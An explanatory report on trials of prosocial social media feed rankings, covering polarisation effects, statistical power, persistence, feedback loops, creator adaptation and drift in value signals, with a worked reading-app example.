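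The pooled figures for time may not describe all five rankers. On every platform, they match the figures for the two bridging rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes, whereas a simple average of all five results would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The figures probably match because the statistical model compares people whose intervention started on the same date, and it assigns most of the control group the earliest date, when only the bridging rankers had started.

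Recruiters screened more than 250,000 people. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The treated and control groups dropped out at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But people who keep a researcher's extension for months and do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer may differ from other people.

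The null result on well-being is more informative than many, because the trial was large enough to rule out an average change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. But platforms at the workshop on non-engagement signals reported that ranking changes seldom affect well-being by more than that, so the rankers may have had a typical effect that the trial was too small to detect.

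### Why other trials found something different

Piccardi and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect in much less time. After a week of seeing fewer hostile posts, people felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and after a week of seeing more, they felt 2.5 points colder. The Challenge's 1.5 points measures the gap in warmth between the parties, which includes any cooling towards people's own side, so the results aren't directly comparable. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, who had more to gain from the change. Both estimates are uncertain, with plausible values from just above zero to more than four points.

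The two versions of their paper seem to differ on engagement. The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The like rate was already lower in the preprint (4.15% of posts against 4.96% in the control group), so it is safer to assume that cleaner feeds slightly reduce engagement.

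Meta and outside academics changed feeds for longer in their studies of the 2020 US election and found no effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), 23,377 Facebook users took part in a trial that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources for three months. Other studies in the series switched people to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or removed political advertisements.

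The difference most likely arose because Meta tested cruder changes. A post from the other party may be a thoughtful argument or an insult, and a chronological feed can contain any amount of either. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives the same explanation, and a newer experiment on X supports it. When Gauthier and colleagues (2026) moved people between the ranked and chronological feeds, some political opinions shifted but affective polarisation didn't.

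Facebook's comparison group may also have been unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the study of chronological feeds didn't account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its news feed after the election. If the emergency ranking was suppressing bad content, the study compared the chronological feed with a better version of Facebook than people normally saw.

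Another study from the Meta collaboration, published in July 2026, removed untrustworthy sources from people's feeds and found no measurable change in their beliefs. Most users had rarely seen such sources. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by a misinformation researcher, warns that platforms may use the result to avoid blame. An average can hide a strong effect on a few people. If removing these sources changed the beliefs of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and nobody else's, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations.

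*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), the Bluesky trial mentioned earlier, measured what people believed about others. Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users and people who post constantly.

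After the election, the engagement feed contained 23.1% more moral, emotional and group-against-group content than the chronological feed. People who used the engagement feed perceived more dislike between the two parties and were worse at judging what kinds of political post others found acceptable. The redesigned feed improved that judgment but didn't significantly reduce hostility.

This doesn't contradict the Challenge. Brady and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect in the Challenge was about a seventh of that size. Detecting an effect that small takes roughly 50 times as many people. Brady and colleagues also studied regular Bluesky users, and an effect on Bluesky may not carry over to Facebook.

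A team should also ask people directly about the posts a ranking picks, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* did on Twitter. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose, and those tweets also tended to make them angry or sad. Their answers were enough to show that engagement didn't match what people said they wanted, but not whether a different feed would leave them less hostile months later.

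### Checking that the effect lasts

Some effects disappear quickly. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Their feelings towards the other party were still warmer at that point, but nobody measured them again a month later.

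The Challenge gives better evidence of persistence because most people had been using their ranker for three or four months by the final survey. The researchers think users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the novelty had probably worn off. They also argue that a ranking change is more sustainable than a single conversation or advertisement. These one-off treatments reduce polarisation by 5.4 points on average, but the effect may not last. That is a fair argument for changing the ranking, but the effect on users may still fade even if the new ranking stays in place.

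To find out whether the benefit lasts, the reading app could keep a random 2% of readers on the old ranking for a year and ask all readers each Sunday whether they were glad of the time they had spent. If the share who say yes is six percentage points higher under the new ranking in the second month but no higher in the tenth, the benefit was temporary. The difference could also grow, much as YouTube's watch time recovered months after the company demoted "trashy" videos.

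### Training on the ranking's own results

A ranking changes the data used to train the next version. Suppose the app shows article E only to readers who care about poverty, and 95% of them say it was worth their time. A model trained on those answers may predict that nearly all readers would say the same, though only 80% of a random sample would have.

Luck can also have lasting effects. If two articles are equally good but one happens to get ten early likes, a ranking based on total likes will show that one more, and it will get even more likes. Ranking by likes per view removes that advantage but is unreliable for new articles, since three likes from ten views may be chance.

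*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney et al., 2026) registers a trial of three ranking rules on a Bluesky news feed. The trial assigns about 9,000 users to nine "worlds", three for each rule. Likes in one world don't affect the ranking in another, so if a post does well in one world and badly in the other two with the same rule, the difference must come from luck and feedback, not from the rule. The researchers expect that rules which spread attention more evenly will also make it harder to predict which posts succeed. The intervention was due to end in September 2026, and the registration contains no results.

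They measure quality on a separate chronological feed, where the ranking rules under test can't influence what people like. They also adjust for small numbers:

quality = (likes and other positive reactions + 10r) / (views + 10)

If the average rate of positive reactions on that feed is 2%, a post with three positive reactions from ten views scores 16% instead of 30%. The reading app could similarly show every reader a few random articles and use only their answers about those articles to check its value signal.

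### When creators adapt

In all of these trials, almost everyone who wrote posts was writing for the old ranking. If a platform adopted a new one, they would notice what succeeded and change what they wrote. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that debates about feeds miss this effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn which ones spread, and what is available to read gradually changes. A ranked feed could therefore do serious harm even if a three-month trial finds that it persuades nobody.

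Clementson's article is a commentary, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but doesn't measure it. But after Facebook promoted "meaningful social interactions", political parties said the change had pushed them to be more negative, which fits the argument. An experiment comparing readers with the new and old rankings would have missed most of this, because both groups would have seen the parties' new posts.

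The year-long comparison group also fails to detect changes in what publishers write. Suppose 60% of what the app shows under its new ranking is worth reading, compared with 40% under the old one. Publishers then respond to the new ranking by writing better articles, and the figures rise to 70% and 50%. The new ranking has raised the share worth reading by 30 points, from 40% to 70%, but the comparison shows a gain of 20. It would also show 20 if publishers wrote worse articles and the figures fell to 50% and 30%. To detect such changes, the app could launch the ranking in one language several months before another and compare what publishers in each language write.

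The Challenge's researchers expect the benefits to grow when creators respond, phones are included, and less polarised people share less polarising posts. All three effects are plausible, but creators can learn to satisfy a classifier without becoming more constructive.

Under the published weights for the ranker that moved toxic posts down, a post can rise in people's feeds without losing any of its insults. The ranker adds a sixth of the classifier scores for personal story and respect, and subtracts an eighth of the score for insult and an eighteenth of the score for moral outrage. An angry post that scores 0.8 for insult, 0.6 for moral outrage and 0 for everything else therefore totals −0.13. If its author adds an anecdote that scores 0.9 as a personal story and a polite opening that scores 0.6 for respect, the total rises to +0.12 and the post moves up.

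### When the signal loses its meaning

Even when nobody is gaming the system, choosing the items with the highest scores favours those the model has overrated. If two articles are equally worthwhile and the model overrates one of them, readers will see that one. The more weight the app gives to a value signal, the more of these mistakes reach the top of the list.

A signal that passed its audit at launch can fail a year later. The team should repeat the audit on recent articles and keep at least one measure of success that the ranking never uses. In this invented example, the app ranks by its label for caring but doesn't use the human ratings or the Sunday survey, so either can serve as that measure.

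| Time since launch | Average label for caring (0–6) | Average human rating (0–6) | Readers glad of their time that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2.0 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 2.6 | 66% |
| 12 months | 3.4 | 2.1 | 61% |

The human ratings show that the labels stopped measuring caring accurately at some point after the third month, and the survey shows that readers have lost most of the benefit. A team that looked only at the labels would miss this and think the app was still improving. Raising the value weight would make the problem worse. The team needs to relabel recent articles, including those the classifier misclassified, and retrain the classifier before adjusting anything else.
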